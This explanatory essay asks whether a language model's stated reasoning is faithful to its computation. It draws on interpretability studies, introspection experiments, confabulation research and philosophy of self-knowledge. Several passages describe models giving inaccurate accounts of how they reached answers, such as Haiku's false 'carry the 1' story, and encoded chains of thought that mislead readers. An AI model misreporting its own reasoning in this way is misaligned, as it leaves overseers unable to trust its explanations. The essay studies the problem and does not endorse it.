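# Faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning: introspective access or functional dependence

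## How a model comes to state its reasoning, and two senses of "faithful"

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write out reasoning before it gives an answer, and it can explain an answer it has already given. Researchers call such text faithful when it is true to the process that produced the answer, which people understand in two ways. Some take it to mean that the model has access to its own computation and describes it in the text. Others require only that the text and the computation depend on each other, so that changing one would change the other, whether or not any part of the model observes another.

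A simple addition problem illustrates the difference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It found two parallel routes. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, with internal components for "something near 36 plus something near 60" feeding a component for "the sum is near 92". The other computes only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results combine into 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

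That answer is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorised the single-digit addition table, including 6 + 9. But none of the routes that Lindsey and colleagues describe involves carrying the one. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums through backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Because it learned these in different ways, there is no particular reason to expect its explanation to match its method.

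The evidence is limited to one model from 2024 doing one kind of sum. It comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components influenced which others on one prompt, and the researchers draw it from a simplified stand-in for the model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also checked some components in the real model. The 6-plus-9 component also helps predict a publication year in a journal citation, and when they swapped it for a 9-plus-9 component, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This gives the last-digit route some causal support.

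A hypothetical second model is given the same sum, writes out the school method first (6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9), and takes its answer from those lines. If someone changed "carry the 1" to "carry 0", it would answer 85. Haiku wrote the same words, but as a false description of a computation it had already finished, whereas the second model uses them to work out its answer. The second model could write them without any introspective access to its own computation.

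### Tokens, forward passes and hidden states

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model runs the whole sequence of tokens so far through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and other layers process the information at each position. Each layer passes its results to the next as long arrays of numbers called hidden states, or activations. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token. The program uses this prediction to pick a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

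Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's input, S_k is the sequence after k rounds, M is one pass of the model, and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval they can read the board and add a single word. Anyone in that position would start writing down intermediate results. The imagined adder's "carry the 1" is a note of this sort.

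On each pass, the model rebuilds the earlier hidden states exactly from the tokens or, in practice, keeps some of them in a cache to save computation. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the text. In the addition example, Haiku's attention layers could in principle still reach states from the computation of 95 while it was writing its explanation. The explanation was wrong even though the architecture does not by itself rule out a true report.

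*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, explains why writing out steps helps a model. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can complete in one pass. Each further token gives it another pass, and the text serves as external memory between passes. Some of the surveyed studies found attention components that pick out the model's own earlier tokens and carry the interim result forward. In a counting task, such a component attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5". Written steps help most in mathematics and symbolic logic, and the gains are often negligible on questions that mostly call for knowledge.

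Written steps can carry the results a computation needs without describing how it got them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence found in counting problems, where a formula gives each number from the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth number, 42, first writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and it needs all of them. Hardly anyone would call that list an explanation of how it computed 42, since the list doesn't include the formula. A variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it uses one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

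The example shows what could happen, but Levy and colleagues concede that real models may be less strange. Training on vast amounts of ordinary language could make a model more likely to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, even when the words serve as working memory. Levy and colleagues leave open whether it does.

### Text before the answer, text after it, and the summary on the screen

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can draw on when it produces that answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a prompting trick that improved models' performance on simple logic and arithmetic by asking them to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to write such text without being asked. An after-the-fact explanation, such as Haiku's account of its sum, is text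 that a model writes after its answer to say how or why it gave that answer.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, so the chain of thought need not be a cause of the answer even though it comes first in the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and they tested for it by cutting chains short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. They note that reasoning can be faithful even if the model wrote it after the conclusion was certain, and that reasoning that does affect the answer can still be unfaithful, though in fewer ways.

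No such test is possible for an after-the-fact explanation, because the text comes too late to influence the answer. Often the model also lacks access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company discards reasoning tokens after each turn in multi-step conversations with models such as o3 and o4-mini. If a user asked in the next turn how the model reached its answer, the model would write its explanation without the chain of thought in its input.

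Most users never see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI exposes the reasoning tokens of these models only in summarized form. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no such text by default. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind also withholds raw chains. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary that two human experts had prepared with the help of another model. Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are exceptions. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the raw text of OpenAI's own open model.

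A summary of a chain of thought can misrepresent the chain, even when the chain itself is faithful. It can also accurately summarize an unfaithful chain. Evidence about raw chains therefore does not carry over to summaries without further checking.

### Faithful and plausible

The present use of "faithful" owes most to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion paper from before chains of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers working on methods for explaining the decisions of language-processing systems kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They trace the term "faithful interpretability" to 1985, but few papers stated which of the two properties they were measuring.

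Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an added component that writes a justification for each decision, which it learns to do from explanations supplied in training. Training rewards the component for writing text like those explanations, but nothing guarantees that the text reflects how the system made the decision. Haiku's explanation of its sum is similar, except that a single network both adds and explains. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

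People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Haiku said it "carried the 1" to get 95. Any reader would accept this, since it is a clear and valid method, but an examination of the model's internal components showed that Haiku had used a different one. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and would make better decisions as a result, although the highlights never show what the model relied on.

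They also wanted to measure how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" because any explanation loses something by simplifying, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

They did not settle what a model's "reasoning process" is. They collected the assumptions that existing tests relied on and left it to others to debate their merit. One of these assumptions is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If the two adders always get their sums right, this assumption counts them as reasoning alike, even though one estimates and the other carries. Lanham and colleagues adopted the definition for chains of thought in 2023, which left open the same question of what a reasoning process is.

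### Access or dependence

Recent papers have started to give the two senses separate names. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studies models whose stored knowledge conflicts with the prompt. It uses "introspective faithfulness" for whether the explanation reflects the state of certainty that drove the decision, and explicitly makes no claim about causal faithfulness in Lanham and colleagues' sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves "faithfulness" for a match between self-description and behaviour, and treats whether the self-description is grounded as a separate question.

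Introspective access is a capacity to report one's own internal states on the basis of those states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the model must have registered the fact about itself before or while reporting it, which excludes descriptions that are correct only by luck.

Functional dependence is a causal link, in either direction, between text and computation. Text-to-answer dependence means that changing the written reasoning would change the answer. Computation-to-text dependence means that the written reasoning would change if the internal process it describes were different. The imagined adder has text-to-answer dependence by construction. Haiku's explanation cannot have it, because Haiku had already given its answer, 95. It is less certain whether the explanation has computation-to-text dependence. If the explanation imitates schoolbook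 text, Haiku would presumably have written the same thing whatever method it used, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test this by changing the method.

The remaining questions are whether introspective access is necessary for faithfulness and whether functional dependence, in one direction or both, is sufficient.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, argues that whether a model's stated reasoning matches its computation is logically independent of whether the model has access to that computation. Her example comes from the same Anthropic study, in which Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by way of an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppose the model had also written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of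 Texas is Austin. This text would match the computation, but on Šekrst's view the model would have written it without accessing the computation, because the same training had shaped both. The written explanation is hypothetical, and the lack of access is Šekrst's claim, not a measured result.

Šekrst does not think such a match between text and computation is worth much, because it lasts only until training favors outputs that break it. She argues that securing the match would require a causal link between the two, and that a model with such a link has been given access to its own internal workings. The last step is open to doubt, because the imagined adder has this link without needing to represent its own states. Its computation produces the lines it writes, and those lines then determine its answer.

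The second part of the question seems harder for those who favor the dependence sense of "faithful". The Catalan program that adds 10 to every number it writes has full text-to-answer dependence, because changing a number on its board changes the result. But a reader who believed the board would be wrong about every number on it.

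## What introspective access would be

Researchers disagree about what would count as introspection in a language model. On the loosest definition, a model introspects when it correctly infers one of its own settings from what it has just written. On the strictest definition, a model could reliably detect changes to its own hidden states and still not be introspecting. The claim that a model "has access to its reasoning" could therefore mean that it meets either of these definitions, or one in between.

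### An accurate report with the right cause

Traditional philosophical accounts treat introspection as immediate, because nothing outside the mind stands between a person and their own mental state, and as privileged, because others must rely on outward signs. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require neither feature. They follow other accounts, on which people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's. On their "lightweight" definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

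This definition excludes some reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model said it had jotted down words, pictured the animals on the savanna, and read the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. It cannot read aloud, and it had no separate step for revision. A charitable reader could match a few of its claims to real events, since the rhyme in the first couplet did influence the rhymes that followed. But Comșa and Shanahan think it far more likely that the model was imitating human writers, in which case the report lacks the causal link they require. Haiku's account of carrying the one also fails their definition, because it is inaccurate.

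### The temperature case

Their positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the sampling program picks each token. On each pass the model gives every possible next token a score z_i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about seven times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, but only about twice as likely at T = 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable and odder as the temperature rises.

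Humans have no temperature setting, so a model cannot copy a human report of one. It also cannot have learned the value in training, because whoever calls the model chooses the value each time. The program applies the temperature only after the model has computed its scores, so the temperature affects only which tokens the program picks.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro directly about its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. When they reminded it that it had one, it judged correctly at 0.5, but at 1.5 it rambled and gave no estimate. They got correct answers by having it write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on that sentence, and then give its temperature as the single word HIGH or LOW. At 0.5 the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and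 factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", described the imagery as unconventional, and answered HIGH.

This satisfies the lightweight definition because the temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the report. Comșa and Shanahan add that the reasoning could also take place in a chain of thought the user never sees. They were illustrating a concept, not measuring an ability, and they note that the model's judgement was not always right.

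Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate, and partly caused by the state it describes, without being introspective. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever, their body temperature helped to cause the report. Intuitively, though, they have not introspected, because they learned of the fever from a thermometer that anyone else in the room could have read.

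Song and colleagues require privileged access, defining introspection as getting information about one's internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could run with the same amount of computation or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives two traditional marks of privileged access: self-knowledge is especially secure, and people sometimes get it by a method that only they can use. Song and colleagues' version instead compares reliability and computation. An outsider can prompt Gemini for a sentence about elephants and judge its style with as little computation as Gemini can, so Gemini has no privileged access in this case. A model would have some privileged access if it could read off a fact about its internal configuration that an outsider could find only with a probe requiring much more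 computation.

They want the stricter definition because people hope that introspective models could reveal things about themselves that outside evaluators would struggle to find out. A model that only does what an evaluator could do by the same method doesn't reveal such things.

They also ran two experiments on the temperature case. In the first, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (World of Warcraft creatures) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, and each model then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. All four nearly always answered HIGH when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when it asked for a factual one. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were judging how creative the sentence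 was, and the prompt affected its creativity more than the temperature did.

The second experiment tested whether models have an advantage in judging their own text. Models judged their own sentences immediately after writing them, and judged both their own and other models' sentences in a fresh prompt. A model could in principle do better on its own text, because it computed the probability of every token and might detect how often the program had picked an unlikely one. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, and accuracy was no better than chance.

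This is a weak test of privilege because accuracy was at chance, so no model could show an advantage. The result is stronger evidence against using the temperature case as an example of the lightweight definition, which requires the report to be accurate. The original Gemini models were no longer available by then, so the comparison with Comșa and Shanahan's examples is indirect.

### Ordinary self-regulation

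In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova objects to the temperature case with a human parallel. Someone writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, and decides from its disordered style that they must have been anxious when they wrote it. They may be right, and the anxiety may have caused the disorder. But they inferred this from past behaviour, and they could make the same inference about the writer of someone else's paragraph.

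Zakharova adds a further condition, which philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. A person who feels hungry can be wrong about many things, but they cannot sensibly wonder whether the hunger is theirs or somebody else's. Philosophers disagree about whether all introspection has this immunity. A model that judges a sampling temperature from a passage of text lacks it, since the passage could have come from another system. Zakharova also argues that models have no persisting subject that could introspect, which would rule out introspection however good their reports were.

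Sampling temperature may be the wrong sort of target for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the judgement that one's arms feel crossed as introspective, but not the judgement that they are crossed. Temperature seems more like the position of one's arms than like a feeling.

Zakharova's broadest objection is that weak definitions count ordinary self-regulation as introspection. She mainly objects to a definition by Kammerer and Frankish, which Comșa and Shanahan present as close to their own. That definition counts a process as introspection if a system uses it to represent its own current mental states in a way that lets the information guide its behaviour. The human body constantly monitors and regulates itself without any introspection, for example through the immune system. A smart heating system can track the temperature of every room, adjust the radiators,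 and send the readings to the owner's phone.

Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova answers that Kammerer and Frankish do not require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so introspection could use the same mechanism as the heating system. If the thermostats happened to track a person's mental states closely, that person could "introspect" by checking the readings. Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who studies their own mind through brain scans, but on Zakharova's reading they never explain which kinds of self-monitoring count as introspection.

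The objection applies only partly to Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which concerns self-reports, so the immune system is not a counterexample. The heating system's messages are a better counterexample if the definition extends to machines in general, because they accurately describe the system's internal readings and are caused by them. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* similarly argues that the lightweight definition is plausible only with more detail about the causal process, because it is easy to think of deviant processes that should not count.

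### A route inside the model

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets out four criteria, the first two of which largely overlap with the lightweight definition. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that the description would change if the state were different. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but if it does so only because training taught it the phrase, the description is not grounded. Grounding is computation-to-text dependence in the case where the text is a self-description. People can require it whether they understand faithfulness as access or as dependence.

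The third criterion, internality, excludes the temperature case. The state must influence the description through processing inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. For example, a model might infer from its strange earlier replies that a user had jailbroken it, meaning tricked it into ignoring its rules. That inference could be useful, but it would not be introspection in this sense.

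A model could have privileged access without internality. If it could interpret its own writing better than any outsider using the same amount of computation, it would meet Song and colleagues' criterion, but it would fail Lindsey's third criterion because the information came through the text.

The criterion also applies to chains of thought. Suppose someone asks the imagined adder, which takes its answer from its written steps, how it got 95. It rereads the line "carry the 1" and replies that it carried the one. This account is correct, and a different line would have led to a different account. It still isn't introspection by Lindsey's criteria, because the adder got the information by reading the line.

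Lindsey's fourth criterion requires a metacognitive representation, an internal state that represents another internal state and not only the task or the world. This excludes a case in which researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate internal components that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", which is a natural way to answer, and the push supplies the last word. The report is accurate and the route was internal, but the model registered nothing about its own state until the word came out. A metacognitive representation in this example would represent "a thought about love", whereas the push alone is just an impulse to say the word.

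Lindsey concedes that he does not demonstrate such representations directly. He tests for them indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. Pushing the model towards "love" does not in itself push it towards "yes", so he reasons that a model which answers "yes" must have registered something about the thought, if only that it was out of place.

### Causal sensitivity and representation

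Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from representations about the model's own task-related representations. In one of their examples, such a representation might contain "My answer was produced by guessing."

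Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does runs on hidden states. When a model judges whether a review is positive, it uses its hidden states to reach the answer, and nobody considers this introspection. A model could also predict how it would respond to a question by working out the response internally and checking it for the property it needed to report. An outsider could not get this from the prompt, but the model would only have done the original task and used the result. They compare the missing element to "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

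Their clearest example is a rule that uses the norm of a hidden state, a single number that measures the state's overall size. Suppose that tampering with a model's hidden states raises the norm, and that the rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering very reliably. Its report would be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and have an internal cause. But the rule only compares a number with a threshold, which doesn't require it to represent the hidden state as a hidden state.

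Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher William Ramsey. A bimetallic strip, made of two metals bonded together, bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little to that description unless some larger system uses the bend as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, a component that reliably triggers a self-describing sentence might be part of a genuine monitor, but its reliability doesn't show that it is.

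The rule also undermines Lindsey's indirect evidence. A component of this kind could also trigger the word "yes" when someone asks about unexpected thoughts, and stay inactive on ordinary trials. The extra step from the injected thought to "yes" would then be causal and involve no recognition of a thought as a thought.

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a system is responding to the world or to its own internal states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a creature trained to call out when it sees red. The creature could be responding to the red apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of red, and an observer would find it hard to tell which. The essay adds that there may be no clear theoretical line between the two, especially if one representation can stand for both the apple's colour and the experience of it.

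Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They describe findings that would make it more credible. A component that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various relevant kinds of abnormality. The rest of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers could also test whether the component follows the tampering or its cue, the norm, by raising the norm without tampering and by tampering without raising the norm.

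Singh and colleagues apply this high standard specifically to the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. They accept that a model could more easily qualify as having self-knowledge if self-knowledge comes from inference, and they set aside the view that people learn what they believe by considering the world.

### Knowing what one thinks and how one came to think it

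Most of these definitions concern access to internal *states*, whereas faithfulness concerns the *process* that led to an answer. Access to one does not guarantee access to the other. Haiku correctly reported that its answer was 95 but gave a wrong account of how it had reached that answer.

Psychologists have drawn this distinction for people since at least the 1960s. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) cites an example from George Miller. People can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people also have little or no direct access to more complex processes, such as judging and choosing, even though they explain these fluently.

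In one of their best-known studies, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to compare four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, but they cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

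Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. People say they prefer a pair of stockings for its quality because that is a more plausible reason than its position. When the true cause is plausible and easy to notice, the same theories lead people to the right answer, but only by coincidence. Haiku seems to have explained its sum in much the same way.

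People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group tended to believe that these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had actually affected how they judged the features.

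An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, most clearly shows the difference between knowing a mental state and knowing the process that produced it. People wrote essays against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, which tends to shift opinions towards the essay. The experimenters then asked for their current opinion and what they had thought a week earlier. They gave the new opinion both times, although their original answers were on record. They could report what they now believed, but had not noticed that it had changed.

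Access to states is also limited. In a study by Zimbardo and colleagues, people agreed to a second round of electric shocks, some for a good reason and some for a flimsy one. Those with the flimsy reason learned faster and showed weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt them less, but they did not report significantly less pain.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will even explain choices they did not make, an effect known as choice blindness. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained why they had preferred the face in front of them.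 One man who had picked a woman without earrings said that he liked earrings.

A more extreme case comes from Gazzaniga and LeDoux's work in the 1970s with split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The half of his brain that could speak had not seen the snow, but he explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

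Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere and fluent explanation that does not match what produced the behaviour. The split-brain result comes from a patient with an unusual brain, and the other experiments use tricks or influences that people would not expect. These results show that people can explain themselves fluently without access to the process, but not that they always do. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, recounts that Ericsson and Simon modelled how people produce self-reports in order to identify when the reports are reliable. Wilson later narrowed the 1977 claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2002 concession that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious.

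*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse a decision process with its causes. If the position of the stockings caused the process but was not part of it, people could fail to mention position and still introspect accurately on how they decided.

That might be a good defense of human introspection, but it would not make the shoppers' explanations faithful. They said they preferred one pair for its quality, but all the pairs were the same. Someone who asks a model why it gave an answer usually wants to know what influenced the answer, and a model could observe its own deliberation perfectly and still not know that.

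## Knowing one's mind by considering the world

Most of the definitions of introspection above depend on how a report of an internal state is produced. Many philosophers think that people usually find out what they believe by considering the world, without examining any internal state. If they are right, a system could report its own beliefs correctly while thinking only about the subject at hand, and it could reason well in writing without describing itself.

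### Evans and the third world war

The idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, quote his 1982 passage on how he would answer the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" He says he would have to attend to exactly the same things as if he were asked "Will there be a third world war?", so he would think about things like armies and alliances rather than about himself. In general, he can work out whether he believes any claim p by using "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p".

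Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. A person who wants to know what they believe looks through the belief to what it is about. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), connects this with G. E. Moore's 1903 remark about perception. Someone who tries to examine their experience of a blue mug finds only the mug and its blueness.

In discussions of AI, "transparency" usually means that people can inspect how a system works. In Evans's sense, which is almost the opposite, a belief is transparent when its owner attends to what the belief is about rather than to the belief itself. People can know what they believe in this way while knowing nothing about their brains. A model might likewise answer correctly about its beliefs even if nobody could say how its hidden states produce them. Publishing a chain of thought lets people read the text,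 but it doesn't let them inspect the mechanism.

Evans's claim that he *must* attend to the world is too strong. Conlan and colleagues point out that someone could truthfully answer that they have never thought about a third world war and have no view. Gertler (2011) notes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that they could also remember telling a friend that morning that they feared one. Most philosophers accept a weaker thesis, that people can generally find out what they believe by considering the world.

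### Why considering the world would tell anyone about their mind

Even the weaker thesis is puzzling, because whether there will be a war is a fact about the world and hardly evidence about what any particular person believes. Moran, Byrne and Boyle each give a different explanation of how considering the world can tell a person what they believe.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) starts from the fact that people make up their minds. Someone who asks themselves whether they believe that war is coming is deciding what to think, not examining themselves as a doctor examines a patient. If they weigh the reasons and conclude that war is coming, that conclusion is their belief. Saying "I believe there will be a war" then commits them to the truth of that belief. Moran, as quoted by Gertler, describes awareness of his belief as "awareness of my commitment to its truth".

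People can learn what they believe by considering the reasons only if their beliefs do follow those reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moran argues that people have a right to assume this because they couldn't think rationally without that right. He concludes that they also have a right to answer questions about their beliefs by considering the reasons. Lucy O'Brien objects that a person would then have to recognise that their reasons for expecting a war are also evidence that they believe it will happen, but people seem to report their beliefs without understanding deliberation in this way.

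Moran does not claim that people always know their attitudes this way. In *Replies to Critics* (2007) he discusses two modes of self-knowledge he calls avowal and attribution. A person avows a belief when they declare it based on the reasons for thinking it true. They attribute a belief to themselves when they rely on evidence about themselves, as when a patient accepts her therapist's opinion that she distrusts her mother.

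Byrne gives a simpler explanation, on which people infer what they believe from how they take the world to be. They follow a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

"p, therefore I believe that p" is a very weak argument, because the truth of p does not make it likely that I believe it. Byrne accepts this but defends the inference on the grounds that people can only infer from premises they believe. Anyone who reasons from "there will be a war" to "I believe there will be a war" therefore already believes that there will be one, which makes the conclusion true.

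The inference "p, therefore I believe that p" gives a true conclusion even when p is false. Byrne borrows an example from André Gallois, in which someone believes they will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so. The belief is unjustified, and no stranger appears. If the person infers "I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger", they are still right about what they believe. Byrne therefore calls the inference "strongly self-verifying". He contrasts it with "p, therefore I know that p", whose conclusion is true only if the person knows p.

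A conclusion can be true without being knowledge, and many philosophers hold that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. Byrne replies that such reasoning usually fails to give knowledge because its conclusion could easily have been false. Conclusions that people reach by his rule are safe, which means that they could not easily have been false. He admits that safety is not enough for knowledge. But he thinks that people do reason this way, so he assumes that it gives them knowledge unless someone finds a compelling reason to doubt it.

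His account also explains why people know their own beliefs better than other people's. The rule practically guarantees a true conclusion about oneself, but nobody can safely conclude that someone else believes it is raining just because it is. Following the rule requires no special faculty for observing the mind, only abilities that people already use to learn about everything else.

Matthew Boyle rejects the idea that people infer what they believe from facts about the world. *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011) argues that this view faces a basic difficulty, and *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, presents it as a dilemma. If a person starts from the fact that they have accepted p, they already know their own mind, so the account is circular. If they start from p itself, then someone who wondered why they thought they believed in a coming war would have to answer,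 "Because there will be one." Boyle calls this inference "mad".

Boyle's alternative involves no inference. To think about whether p is true, a person must have some awareness of how they are treating p, for instance as settled or as a hypothesis they are still examining. On his view, this awareness is part of consciously believing p, not a separate belief about the belief, and reflection makes it explicit. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler notes that in Boyle's recent work the capacity for reflection is a further accomplishment beyond this basic awareness, and questions whether the two parts of the view fit together.

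### Beliefs the method creates and beliefs it misses

In *Doxastic deliberation*, Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that the question "Do I believe p?" can ask either whether to believe p or whether one already does. García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, draws a similar distinction for the answer, "I believe that p." He argues that when this answers the question whether to believe p, it expresses the belief the person has just formed by deliberating, and does not ascribe a belief to them.

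Evans's method seems better suited to deciding what to believe than to finding out what one already believes. Someone who has never thought about a third world war might consider the state of the world and conclude that one is likely. "I believe there will be a war" would then be true, but it would not have been true when the question came up. Gertler compares this with finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You would form a true belief about your toes, but you wouldn't learn whether they were wiggling before.

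Telling people to draw no new conclusions while they consider the question would not solve the problem, because to follow that instruction they would already have to know which conclusions they had drawn before, which is what they were trying to find out.

Gertler considers restricting this method to evidence the person already has. Most adults would say there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have thought about it. They can discover that they believe this by thinking about the moon, as long as they don't look anything up. Gertler argues that the method is then no longer fully transparent, because people have to separate what they already had in mind from anything new. She compares this to a diner who has to say whether they can see in a mirror who is sitting behind them. The diner is interested in the person, but has to keep looking at the mirror.

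Byrne replies that his rule never required a new investigation. Someone who considers whether they believe Obama was born in Hawaii can recall that he was and infer from this that they believe it. Byrne also uses the example against Moran, since the person has not deliberated.

Conlan and colleagues doubt that recall covers every case. They describe a mother who is certain that her son is innocent, although someone has caught him stealing. She can immediately say what she believes, but she never investigated the matter, so she has no finding to recall. Byrne could reply that she asks herself whether her son is innocent, answers yes, and applies the rule. Conlan and colleagues think this abandons the point of looking outward, because she would be attending to an opinion she already held, not to anything about the theft. Her statement about what she believes would still be true.

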